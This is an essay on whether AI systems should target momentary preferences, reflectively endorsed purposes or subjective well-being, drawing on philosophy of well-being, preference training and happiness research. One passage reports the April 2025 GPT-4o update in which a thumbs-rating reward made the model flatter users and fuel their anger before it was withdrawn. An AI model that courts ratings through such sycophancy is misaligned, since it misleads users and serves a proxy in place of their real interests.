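# Endorsed Purposes, Momentary Preferences and Subjective Well-Being in the Design of AI Systems

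## Three things an AI system could serve

Designers can build an AI system to give people what they choose at the moment, to help them with aims they would stand by after thinking them over, or to try to make their lives feel good to them. Often the same behaviour does all three. Someone who asks for help with a broken spreadsheet formula wants it fixed now, will still want it fixed tomorrow, and feels better once it works. When the three goals call for different behaviour, what the designer measures and rewards determines which one the system serves.

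A *momentary preference* is what a person picks, clicks, requests or rates highly at a given moment. A *reflectively endorsed purpose* is an aim that a person stands by after considering it with relevant information and without undue pressure. *Subjective well-being* is how a person's life feels or seems to them, and researchers measure it by asking about mood or life satisfaction. The OECD (2025) uses the term more broadly to include life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings, usually at a particular time) and eudaimonia (a sense that what one does is worthwhile and that one is competent and growing).

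The capability approach is a fourth way to measure how people are faring, based on their *capabilities* rather than their wants or feelings. A capability is a real freedom to do or be something, such as being able to hold a conversation in Spanish.

### A woman who set out to learn Spanish

In a hypothetical case, Ruth joins an evening class because she wants to speak Spanish. Each night she pastes the written exercises into an AI assistant and asks for the answers, which it writes quickly and well. She rates every reply five out of five. She feels content because her evenings are easy and the finished homework makes her think things are going fine.

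The assistant serves Ruth's momentary preferences about as well as it could, and it is also good for her subjective well-being. But it is failing the purpose she endorses, because if a friend pointed out in March that she still couldn't order a meal in Spanish, she would say that this was not what she signed up for. It hasn't added to her capabilities either.

Small changes to the story change these verdicts.

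| Version of the case | Momentary preference | Endorsed purpose | Subjective well-being | Capability in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth wants to speak Spanish; the assistant writes her exercises | Served | Not served | High | No gain |
| Ruth only needs the course certificate | Served | Served | High | No gain |
| The assistant makes Ruth write the exercises herself; she is miserable but learning | Not served | Served | Low | Gain |
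| A teacher told Ruth she could never be fluent, and she gave up the aim | Served | Appears served | High | No gain |

In the certificate version, Ruth does exactly what she did before, but for a different reason. Her requests and ratings don't show that reason, so more data of that kind would not distinguish the two cases. Her Spanish has not improved, but she doesn't care about that, and the certificate might help her get a job. Anyone who judges by capability therefore has to say which capabilities are worth counting.

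The entry for the miserable Ruth is less certain than it looks, because mood and life satisfaction can move in opposite directions. Her mood at the desk is low and she gives the assistant two stars, but her satisfaction with her life as a whole might rise as she begins to follow her Spanish neighbours' conversations.

The Ruth who gave up is the hardest to judge. If asked calmly, she will sincerely say that all she wants is to pass the class. If the teacher was wrong, her present aim rests on false information and does not count as reflectively endorsed, but asking Ruth won't reveal this because she believes the teacher. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a want that forms or fades because a better option is, or seems, out of reach. The capability column lists what she is missing regardless of why she stopped wanting it.

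### Theories of what makes a life go well

Philosophers have long argued over the more general question of what is ultimately good for a person. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted the answers into three groups that are now standard. According to hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

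Targeting mood fits a hedonist view of well-being. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you most value, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and unaware of it. Many people would refuse, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. Parfit makes a related point about someone who strongly wants not to be deceived, but is deceived and never finds out. If only states of mind matter, nothing bad has happened to this person. Ruth would be in the same position if the assistant also told her, falsely, that her Spanish was going very well.

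These cases do not refute hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing it after only a brief discussion of the experience machine, because a hedonist can explain why people refuse to plug in. People who value activities for their own sake probably get more pleasure from them, so the intuition that pleasure isn't everything may itself help people get more pleasure.

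Momentary preferences and endorsed purposes both fall under desire theories of well-being, at opposite ends of the range. These theories owe much of their influence to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices.

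The simplest preference theories count each desire as it arises and add up the fulfilled ones. Parfit objects with a case in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always have one to hand. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If fulfilled desires simply add up, the person who injected you has greatly benefited you. Parfit thinks this absurd, and prefers to count only *global* preferences, which are about some part of your life considered as a whole, or about all of it. On this view the injection was bad for you, because you would prefer not to be an addict.

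Global preferences can still rest on ignorance. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside. In response, the *informed desire* theory defines the best life for you as the one you would want if you knew all the relevant facts. A reflectively endorsed purpose is similar to an informed desire. John Rawls's brilliant mathematician is an awkward case for the theory because, fully informed, she wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her, and others think the example refutes the theory.

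Desire theories face a different difficulty if Ruth has given up on becoming fluent in Spanish. The encyclopedia argues that, on these theories, fulfilling a desire benefits a person only if she actually has that desire. If Ruth no longer wants to speak Spanish, gaining the ability would not benefit her, even if she would want it were she better informed. Parfit avoids this problem by also counting the preferences she would have had in the other lives open to her. If she would have been very glad to have kept going, but is only mildly glad to have stopped, the life with Spanish is better for her.

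Objective list theories count some things as good or bad for people regardless of what they want or enjoy. On Parfit's sample list, knowledge and developing one's abilities are good, and being deceived or manipulated is bad. By that list, Ruth is missing something even if she only wants a certificate. Critics usually object that such theories are élitist. One reply is to count the listed goods only when the person also wants or enjoys them. Another is that a theory of what is good for people does not imply that anyone should impose it. A designer could believe that learning Spanish would be good for Ruth and still hold that the assistant should write her exercises when she asks. The capability approach is closest to this family, though it counts people's freedom to do things rather than whether they do them.

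The targets match the theories of well-being only imperfectly, for two reasons. First, subjective well-being falls under two families of theory. Plant (2020), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that theories which equate well-being with life satisfaction are indistinguishable from the global desire theory. If so, only the mood component of subjective well-being belongs with hedonism. Second, people endorse many purposes that have little to do with their own welfare. Parfit imagines someone who strongly wants a sick stranger to recover and never hears that he did. It is implausible that the recovery made that person's own life go better. An assistant that faithfully served endorsed purposes would therefore sometimes benefit someone other than its user.

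### Preference, utility and reward

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. A *stated preference* is one that the person reports, for instance by rating an answer or saying which of two answers is better. Ruth reveals a preference when she makes her nightly request and states one when she gives five stars. Both preferences are momentary, and stating a preference needn't involve much thought. If someone asked her in the summer to look back over the whole course, her answer would also be a stated preference, but much closer to an endorsed purpose.

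*Utility* is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences obey certain consistency rules, one can describe that person as maximising the expected value of this number. For example, the person must be able to rank any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. An outcome with high utility in this sense need not be pleasant, or good for anybody.

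People's choices are less consistent than the theorem requires, so AI researchers usually add noise to their models of human choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, in which the probability that a person makes a given choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, so better options are more likely but never certain. The paper objects that human errors are systematic rather than random, and that people sometimes have no settled ranking of their options because the values at stake don't trade off against each other.

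*Reward* is the number that a learning system is trained to maximise. It can come from almost any source, such as the score in a game, an automatic check of a mathematical answer, or a human opinion. *Preference training* bases the reward on human opinions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions with good answers. Next they collect human judgements of alternative answers to the same prompts, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

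The judgements may be scores from one to five or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but most often they are comparisons between answers. To turn comparisons into scores, developers typically apply the noisy-choice model to two options at a time. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the comparisons people made. A high score therefore means that raters tend to prefer an answer to the alternatives they were shown, though all of the answers may have been poor. Lambert calls this signal "at best a proxy" for what developers want.

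### Why a designer has to choose

Every reward ranks some answers above others, so none is neutral. Suppose the assistant can give Ruth either the finished exercise or a hint and a suggestion that she try the first line herself. The finished exercise scores higher if the reward is her star rating, and probably also if it is her mood at bedtime. An automatic check for correct Spanish would give the finished exercise full marks too, so rewarding accuracy isn't neutral either. The hint scores higher if the reward is her result on an unaided speaking test three months later. If the reward is her own judgment, at the end of the course, of which evenings she is glad of, the result depends on whether she wanted the language or the certificate. A designer could combine these measures, but would then have to decide how much learning to give up for how much contentment.

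A designer who builds a system to do whatever the user asks has chosen to serve momentary preferences. Relying on paid raters instead of users shifts the choice to whoever decides what the raters are asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters in preference training usually judge whether an answer is good *of its kind*, for example how well it follows the instructions, and not whether it is good for the user as a whole. Preference training therefore doesn't have to optimize for whatever pleases people at the moment. The developer could ask raters which reply would better help someone who is trying to learn.

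The same goes for grading a finished system, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping such behaviour in check, and the thumbs data had likely made things worse. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it does not show what the thumbs data would have done alone. Before the launch, users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users, then began withdrawing the update within days of releasing it.

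In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would reveal the problem when a user comes to regret what she got, but not if Ruth stays content all year because nobody ever speaks Spanish to her.

Developers can also put the choice in writing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals and from their wellbeing. It accepts the kinds of reliance on the model that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. By this standard, Claude could write Ruth's exercises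 if she is taking the class for a certificate, but should hesitate if she has told it that she wants to speak Spanish. The document leaves the balance between these considerations to the model's judgement. If Ruth has not said why she is taking the class, the model would have to ask.

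## How reflective endorsement works and where it breaks

If an assistant asks Ruth why she is taking the class, she may well answer sincerely. But people can sincerely report an aim and disown it an hour later, so endorsing an aim has to involve more than reporting it. Philosophers disagree about what else it involves.

### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Gary Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as a desire for a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about first-order desires. He is most concerned with *second-order volitions*, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. A man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to win out over his other desires, but not if he wants to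 crave heroin only to learn how the craving feels, because he doesn't want to act on it.

Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same physical condition and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may plan cleverly how to get his next dose, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would take steps to renew it. Frankfurt holds that this man takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

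A record of only what the three men took would show no difference between them, so revealed preferences cannot detect endorsement in this sense. But the standard is low, because Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. The willing addict endorses his craving but may know nothing about what the drug will do to him.

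Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised the more basic objection that a second-order desire is only another desire. If a man's craving conflicts with his wish to be sober, adding a desire about those desires merely increases "the number of contenders". He might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and the same could happen at every higher level. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and thought a person could end it by committing decisively to one desire, after which no question about higher levels remains open. Watson replied that this is either arbitrary or an admission that commitment is what makes a desire someone's own. If it is, a person can commit directly to a course of action and doesn't need the levels.

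Watson instead separates what people value from what they desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. More often, people see some good in what they desire, but want it more strongly than they value it. On Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say define a good and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. This stops the regress because people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of their other values, and if they set all of them aside at once, they would have no standpoint left to judge from.

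The account also explains why it matters when and how people are asked what they value. Some desires affect a person's judgement only while they last, so she may call something worthwhile in the evening that she disapproves of both before and after. People also have attitudes that sound like values but aren't, as when someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked still feels that it is, long after he has stopped seeing any reason to save his marriage. Watson concedes that it is "something of a fiction" to credit most people with a worked-out conception of the good. Most have some long-term aims and principles they would defend, and an observer looking for endorsed purposes shouldn't expect to find much more.

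### What a better-informed self would want

Calm reflection does not correct ignorance. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Even if she valued the marriage calmly, it would still be a mistake. The informed desire theory addresses cases like hers, and full-information accounts turn the theory into a procedure. Each of these accounts must specify whom to inform, what to tell them, and what to ask them afterwards.

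In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed informing the actual person through a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may use prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or relaxation techniques, because any of these could introduce someone else's values. A desire counts as rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades.

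Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no information will shift them, and that these would count as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then have a rational desire to overeat. He suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that information doesn't affect. This seems sensible, but it means the procedure supports far fewer desires than Brandt thought.

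Other versions add much more. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an account in which the person knows about every life open to her, can understand what she knows, has experienced all of those lives, and reasons well about how to achieve her ends. This idealised person may have little in common with the original one. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's ideal self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The ideal self's wish to prove another theorem has little bearing on what would be a good life for the labourer.

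Peter Railton's solution is to treat the ideal self as an adviser. In *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986), he starts with an ordinary person, A, and imagines A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about means. A+ says what he would want himself to want if he were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear fluids would soon help. He also takes into account how distasteful Lonnie would find the fluids. He would still want himself to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie.

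| Account | Whom it informs | What it adds | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | The actual person | Relevant facts, repeated vividly | Which desires survive? |
| Full information with experience | An ideal self | Knowledge and experience of every available life | What does the ideal self want for itself? |
| Railton | An ideal self | Complete knowledge of the person and the situation | What would the ideal self want to want in the person's place? |

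The adviser needs some standard for giving advice, and Shemmer points out that the account doesn't supply one. An ideal self who wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self might be cruel. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means caring about someone's well-being, which is what the account is meant to define. Zhuang (2025) similarly argues that Railton's account either is circular or has difficulty explaining why the person should care about the result.

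This is a serious problem for a definition of well-being, but a smaller one for someone who just wants to help Lonnie. A friend already wishes him well and can ask "what would he want if he knew?" to work out how to help.

### Objections to the ideal adviser

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach "unworkable", and Connie Rosati published a similar critique the following year. As Shemmer summarises their main argument, a fully informed adviser would have to know what all possible lives are like from the inside and compare them, but seeing an event from one point of view can rule out seeing it from another.

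Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing between these lives means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normally, you would already need to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

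Having the adviser try the lives one after another doesn't obviously help. If she remembers her earlier lives, they will affect how she experiences the later ones, so the order matters. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts may contradict each other. The writer Gwern, who outlines these options in *Against Utilitarianism*, answers that Sobel is asking for an adviser who never errs, a standard that no ethical system could meet. Gwern also reports a reply by Anton Tupa, who doubts that one has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to judge it, since knowing the facts about that life may be enough. A reader adds that some lives may not be comparable. An account of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness needn't settle every borderline case.

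Another response is to require less information. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require full knowledge of a person's options, not to an account based on what the person is capable of knowing. Don Loeb, a critic who sides with Sobel, objects that if the relevant information is only the science of a person's own day, what is good for her will depend implausibly on when she lives.

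Loeb's point counts against the modest version as a definition of what is good, and so does the possibility that the adviser makes mistakes. If something is good for Ruth *because* the adviser wants it for her, the adviser can't be wrong about whether it is good for her. But informed preference can still be evidence of what Ruth would stand by, since evidence can be fallible and limited.

Rosati's other objection is that even a coherent adviser may lack authority over the actual person. The adviser needs empathy to understand how friends feel when someone freely points out their faults. The actual person may have none, and may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. Norlin compares this person to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

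Railton's account offers an answer to a person who already has doubts. People wonder whether something is really good for them because they suspect that they know too little or haven't thought clearly. Learning what they would want without those defects addresses that worry. Beaulieu (1997) adds that people's motivation also includes ideals about who they want to be, which may conflict with their other desires. An unkind person who wishes she were kinder therefore has a reason of her own to listen to the empathetic adviser.

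These replies work for Lonnie, who drinks to settle his stomach and was wrong only about which drink would help. They don't work for someone who has no doubts and no such ideal. The more the idealisation changes what a person cares about, rather than what she believes, the less reason she has to accept the result as her own.

### Preferences about a whole life

In Parfit's addictive drug example, a person given the drug could know everything about it and still wake up every morning wanting it, so by Brandt's test the desire would be rational.

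Parfit's global preferences deal with the case because they are about a person's life as a whole rather than what she wants each morning. Taking the drug every day can still be reasonable. In Parfit's example, the desire becomes very painful if it goes unfulfilled for an hour, so once the victim is addicted she has good reason to take the next dose. She can do so every day and consistently wish that nobody had ever given her the first one.

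Plant equates theories of this kind with life-satisfaction theories and argues that they are the only theories of well-being on which individuals decide what makes their lives go well for them. That is much of their appeal, but it also makes them vulnerable if the drug changes what the person decides. Suppose the injection turned a man into Frankfurt's willing addict, pleased with his life as a whole. He would now rank the addicted life above the sober one, reversing the ranking he gave before the injection. Parfit suggests also counting the preferences a person would have had in other lives, which would include both rankings but give no way to choose between them if each version of the man is equally sure that his own life is better.

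### Changes that nobody can endorse beforehand

Some changes in ordinary life have the same structure. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. She also imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try it.

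You would normally endorse a choice by imagining each outcome and asking how much you value it. If Paul is right, you can't do that here, because you can't imagine the new life well enough and your values may have changed by the time it arrives. Other people's reports, including surveys of how satisfied parents are, give some guidance, but they come from people whom parenthood or becoming a vampire has already changed. Paul suggests deciding instead by whether you want to discover what the new life, and the new preferences that come with it, would be like.

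In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist describes the general difficulty as finding a stable standard when the preferences that set it are unstable. He argues that theories which combine objective worth with endorsement face this difficulty too. If being married and being unmarried are equally worthwhile, a theory might let the person's preference break the tie. But if her preference depends on which life she is living, it can favour whichever life she has or, if she is unlucky, whichever one she doesn't have.

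Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) examines slower changes that people work at. Someone might take a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't yet say what is good about it, since that is what she hopes to learn, and for now she may need the prospect of a good grade to keep her listening. Callard thinks the student is still acting rationally. Her reason is provisional, and she knows it is a poor version of a better one she will understand later.

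The music student endorses the attempt, but she can't yet endorse the love of music with real understanding. A strict test of informed endorsement in advance would therefore discourage her from one of the more worthwhile things she could do. Her aspiration would pass a test applied only after the change was complete, but so would the willing addict's addiction. A formal objective that scores each life from its final standpoint has the same problem. Callard's account partly distinguishes the two cases, because the student is trying to grasp a value and can tell along the way whether she is making progress, while the addict wakes up one morning with his new outlook already in place.

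### Extrapolating humanity

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as the goal for an extremely powerful AI system. The proposal applies the idea of an informed self to everyone at once. Roughly, the system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an outcome than to bring one about.

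Yudkowsky explained the mechanism in a discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The system observes a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions. If she mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model will predict that she drinks it. The system then separates what she ultimately values from what she believes, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that she will choose the water. He stressed that a machine needs a procedure it can at least approximate, and that telling it to do what is good helps no more than telling a chess program to make good moves.

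He did not think the procedure was easy to specify, because human decision-making is messy and adding knowledge to a model of it does not produce a consistent set of goals. He also faced a version of Parfit's drug problem: an accurate model would predict that heroin would make him want more heroin, and he did not want the system to treat that as a reason to give him any. He therefore preferred a procedure in which his current values judge his possible future desires. This lets him reject the desire for heroin, but it also means that people who have never loved classical music judge whether a love of it is worth having.

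He favoured a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a person's possible ideal selves share power in a kind of parliament when they disagree. A reader of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asked why anyone should accept a parliament as the solution within one person when it does not settle whose values are right among many people.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that they may lead to different values. Your idealised self might think alone for a century or spend it arguing with friends, and might read the case for a religion before or after the case against it. Shemmer gives an example in which the ideal self converts to a religion. The conversion is rationally permissible, but nothing he has learned requires it, so another equally careful version of him might never have converted.

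Railton hoped that one could get from an ordinary person to A+ through a series of small changes in belief, but he acknowledged that this assumes the order of the changes does not affect the result, which he called a big "if".

Carlsmith argues that there may be nothing that makes one procedure for idealizing your attitudes the best. You can't ask your ideal self which procedure to use without first choosing one to produce that self, and consulting your present attitudes means relying on what you wanted to improve.

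David Enoch (2005), quoted by a reader of *Against Utilitarianism*, makes a related argument using the example of a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading *made* it that time, a flat battery would be no defect. Likewise, if what is good for people depends entirely on what their ideal selves want, it is hard to see what would make one idealisation more accurate than another. One possible answer is that the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the actual marriage, which differs from the one she pictures, so correcting her picture serves the desire she already has. But this justifies only giving her facts about the marriage. It gives us no way to decide which of two well-informed, calm versions of her to believe when they disagree.

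Carlsmith still thinks reflection is useful. Nearly any sensible procedure would lead Lonnie to put down the milk, and when different procedures give the same answer, that is good evidence that a person would stand by it. When their answers differ, he thinks people partly have to decide what to value, because there is no existing answer to discover.

### When someone else produces the endorsement

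So far the idealised selves have disagreed because of chance differences in what they read or whom they met, but another person could also deliberately produce the endorsement. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom somebody else deliberately addicted, and holds that both the addict and the other person may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. In Frankfurt's view, the addict's responsibility depends on his current attitude towards his desire, regardless of how he came to have it.

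In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson objected that this does not address indoctrination. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, society conditions people to be content, yet they may have second-order volitions and act on them. Watson added in a footnote that the objection applies equally to his own account. A conditioned citizen can sincerely explain, in a cool moment, why her life is good.

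Full information helps against influence that relies on falsehoods or on hiding how it works. Brandt's procedure excludes the influence of prestige and rewards during reflection, and A+ knows the person's whole history, including who tried to change her mind and how. Some people would drop a desire on learning that an advertiser had planted it. But all values have causes, and someone who learns that she got her love of music from her mother doesn't usually give up music. Learning where a desire came from gives a person reason to reject it only if she objects to that kind of origin, and a thorough influence could change what she objects to. Some tests of autonomy therefore consider both how a desire arose and whether the person approves of it.

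Suppose someone spends a year persuading Ruth, without saying anything false, to care about certificates instead of Spanish. An ideal adviser who knows exactly what happened could still recommend the certificate, if the advice is based on what Ruth cares about the following summer. An adviser with the same facts would recommend Spanish if the advice is based on what she cared about when she joined the class. The facts about that year don't settle which of these starting points to use.

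## How subjective well-being is measured and why it differs from choice

If we ask Ruth how she feels, she could answer for this minute, for yesterday or for her life as a whole, and her honest answers may differ. Subjective well-being is therefore harder to target than it looks, even though measuring it doesn't require us to work out what a better-informed Ruth would endorse, as identifying her endorsed purposes does.

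### Three ways of asking

The most direct method is *experience sampling*. Participants carry a beeper or phone that goes off at unpredictable times, and they record what they are doing and how they feel when it does. They report feelings as they have them, so memory can't distort the reports much. But the interruptions are tiresome, and people may ignore the signal when they are busy.

*A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Day Reconstruction Method as an alternative to experience sampling. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and say what they were doing, whom they were with and how they felt. Going through the day in order is meant to reduce recall errors. The reports of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. This supports using the method to estimate averages,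 but it doesn't show how accurately any one woman remembered her day.

In the third method, people give an overall judgement of their lives. The standard question, in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 to 10. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were asking about life satisfaction in national surveys.

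To measure mood, the OECD recommends asking how much of yesterday a person felt happy, worried, calm or sad. Each feeling gets its own scale, since someone can be very happy and very worried on the same day. When asked about periods longer than about 24 hours, people tend to report how they generally feel or how they remember feeling. Because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, the OECD considers these questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. The answers can show how a population is doing, but one person's answer is weak evidence of how they felt over the month.

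Small survey details also affect the answers. People report higher well-being over the phone than in person, and the OECD advises against asking these questions straight after questions about income or discrimination. People also use rating scales differently, so Ruth's seven may not represent the same level of well-being as her neighbour's.

### Adding up the moments

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish *decision utility*, which economists infer from choices, from *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad something feels. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock, but he has forgotten it by the next morning, so he is indifferent between them. An observer who knew only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

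The basic quantity in their theory is *instant utility*, $u(t)$, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is at time $t$. It is positive for pleasant moments, negative for unpleasant ones and zero for neutral ones. The total experienced utility of an episode lasting from time 0 to time $T$ is

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

If a person gives ratings at regular intervals, this amounts to multiplying each rating by the time it covers and adding up the results.

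The formula follows from a few conditions. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its total, and making any moment feel better never makes the total worse. The plain integral also requires equal steps on the rating scale to represent equal differences in feeling. If the ratings only put moments in order, they must first be rescaled, and replacing part of an episode with a better part must also improve the whole, whatever comes before or after.

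On this account, the order of the moments therefore doesn't matter. A morning of tennis can make a strenuous walk less appealing, but the ratings taken during the walk already include that effect. The formula is meant only to measure how much pleasure or pain an episode contained. The claim that this is what matters requires a separate value judgement.

People's memories don't follow the formula. Suppose someone rates their discomfort from 0 to 10 every five minutes during two episodes of loud drilling noise. Their ratings are 2, 5 and 8 in one episode and 2, 5, 8 and 4 in the other.

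| | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total discomfort (rating × minutes) | 75 | 95 |
| Average of worst and final ratings | 8 | 6 |

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports that people who saw series of discomfort ratings for two episodes judged the second much less unpleasant, even though it contained everything in the first plus five more minutes of discomfort. The average of the ratings at the worst and final moments predicts such judgements well, a pattern known as the *peak-end rule*.

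### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. In one trial, 32 male students each held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the researchers gradually warmed it to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the long trial first. The researchers had told the students to expect a third trial, and after the first two let them choose which one to repeat.

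Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial. Among the 21 whose reported pain had clearly fallen in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose it. The other 11 split almost evenly, as the peak-end rule predicts. In a repeat without continuous pain ratings, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

Most of the students could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when they chose. One muttered afterwards that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". The researchers call the choice a mistake because they don't believe anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred another half-minute in the water. In related work, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always picked the short one.

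This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that vivid information improves preferences. Experiencing both trials should normally inform a choice better than reading a description, but it led most of the students to choose the worse option. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference a doctor should respect if patients who had experienced both versions of a painful procedure wanted the longer one.

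In a later trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many it was less painful than what came before. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other half did.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall judgements of an experience. Duration had essentially no effect on those judgements, and the average of all the moments predicted them about as well as the peak and end did. Remembered feelings are therefore a reasonable guide to how pleasant an experience was on average, but not to how much pleasure or pain it contained in total, which also depends on how long it lasted.

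### Choosing something other than happiness

The students in the cold-water experiment presumably wanted less pain and misjudged how to get it. People may also knowingly choose something they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but left time for only six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

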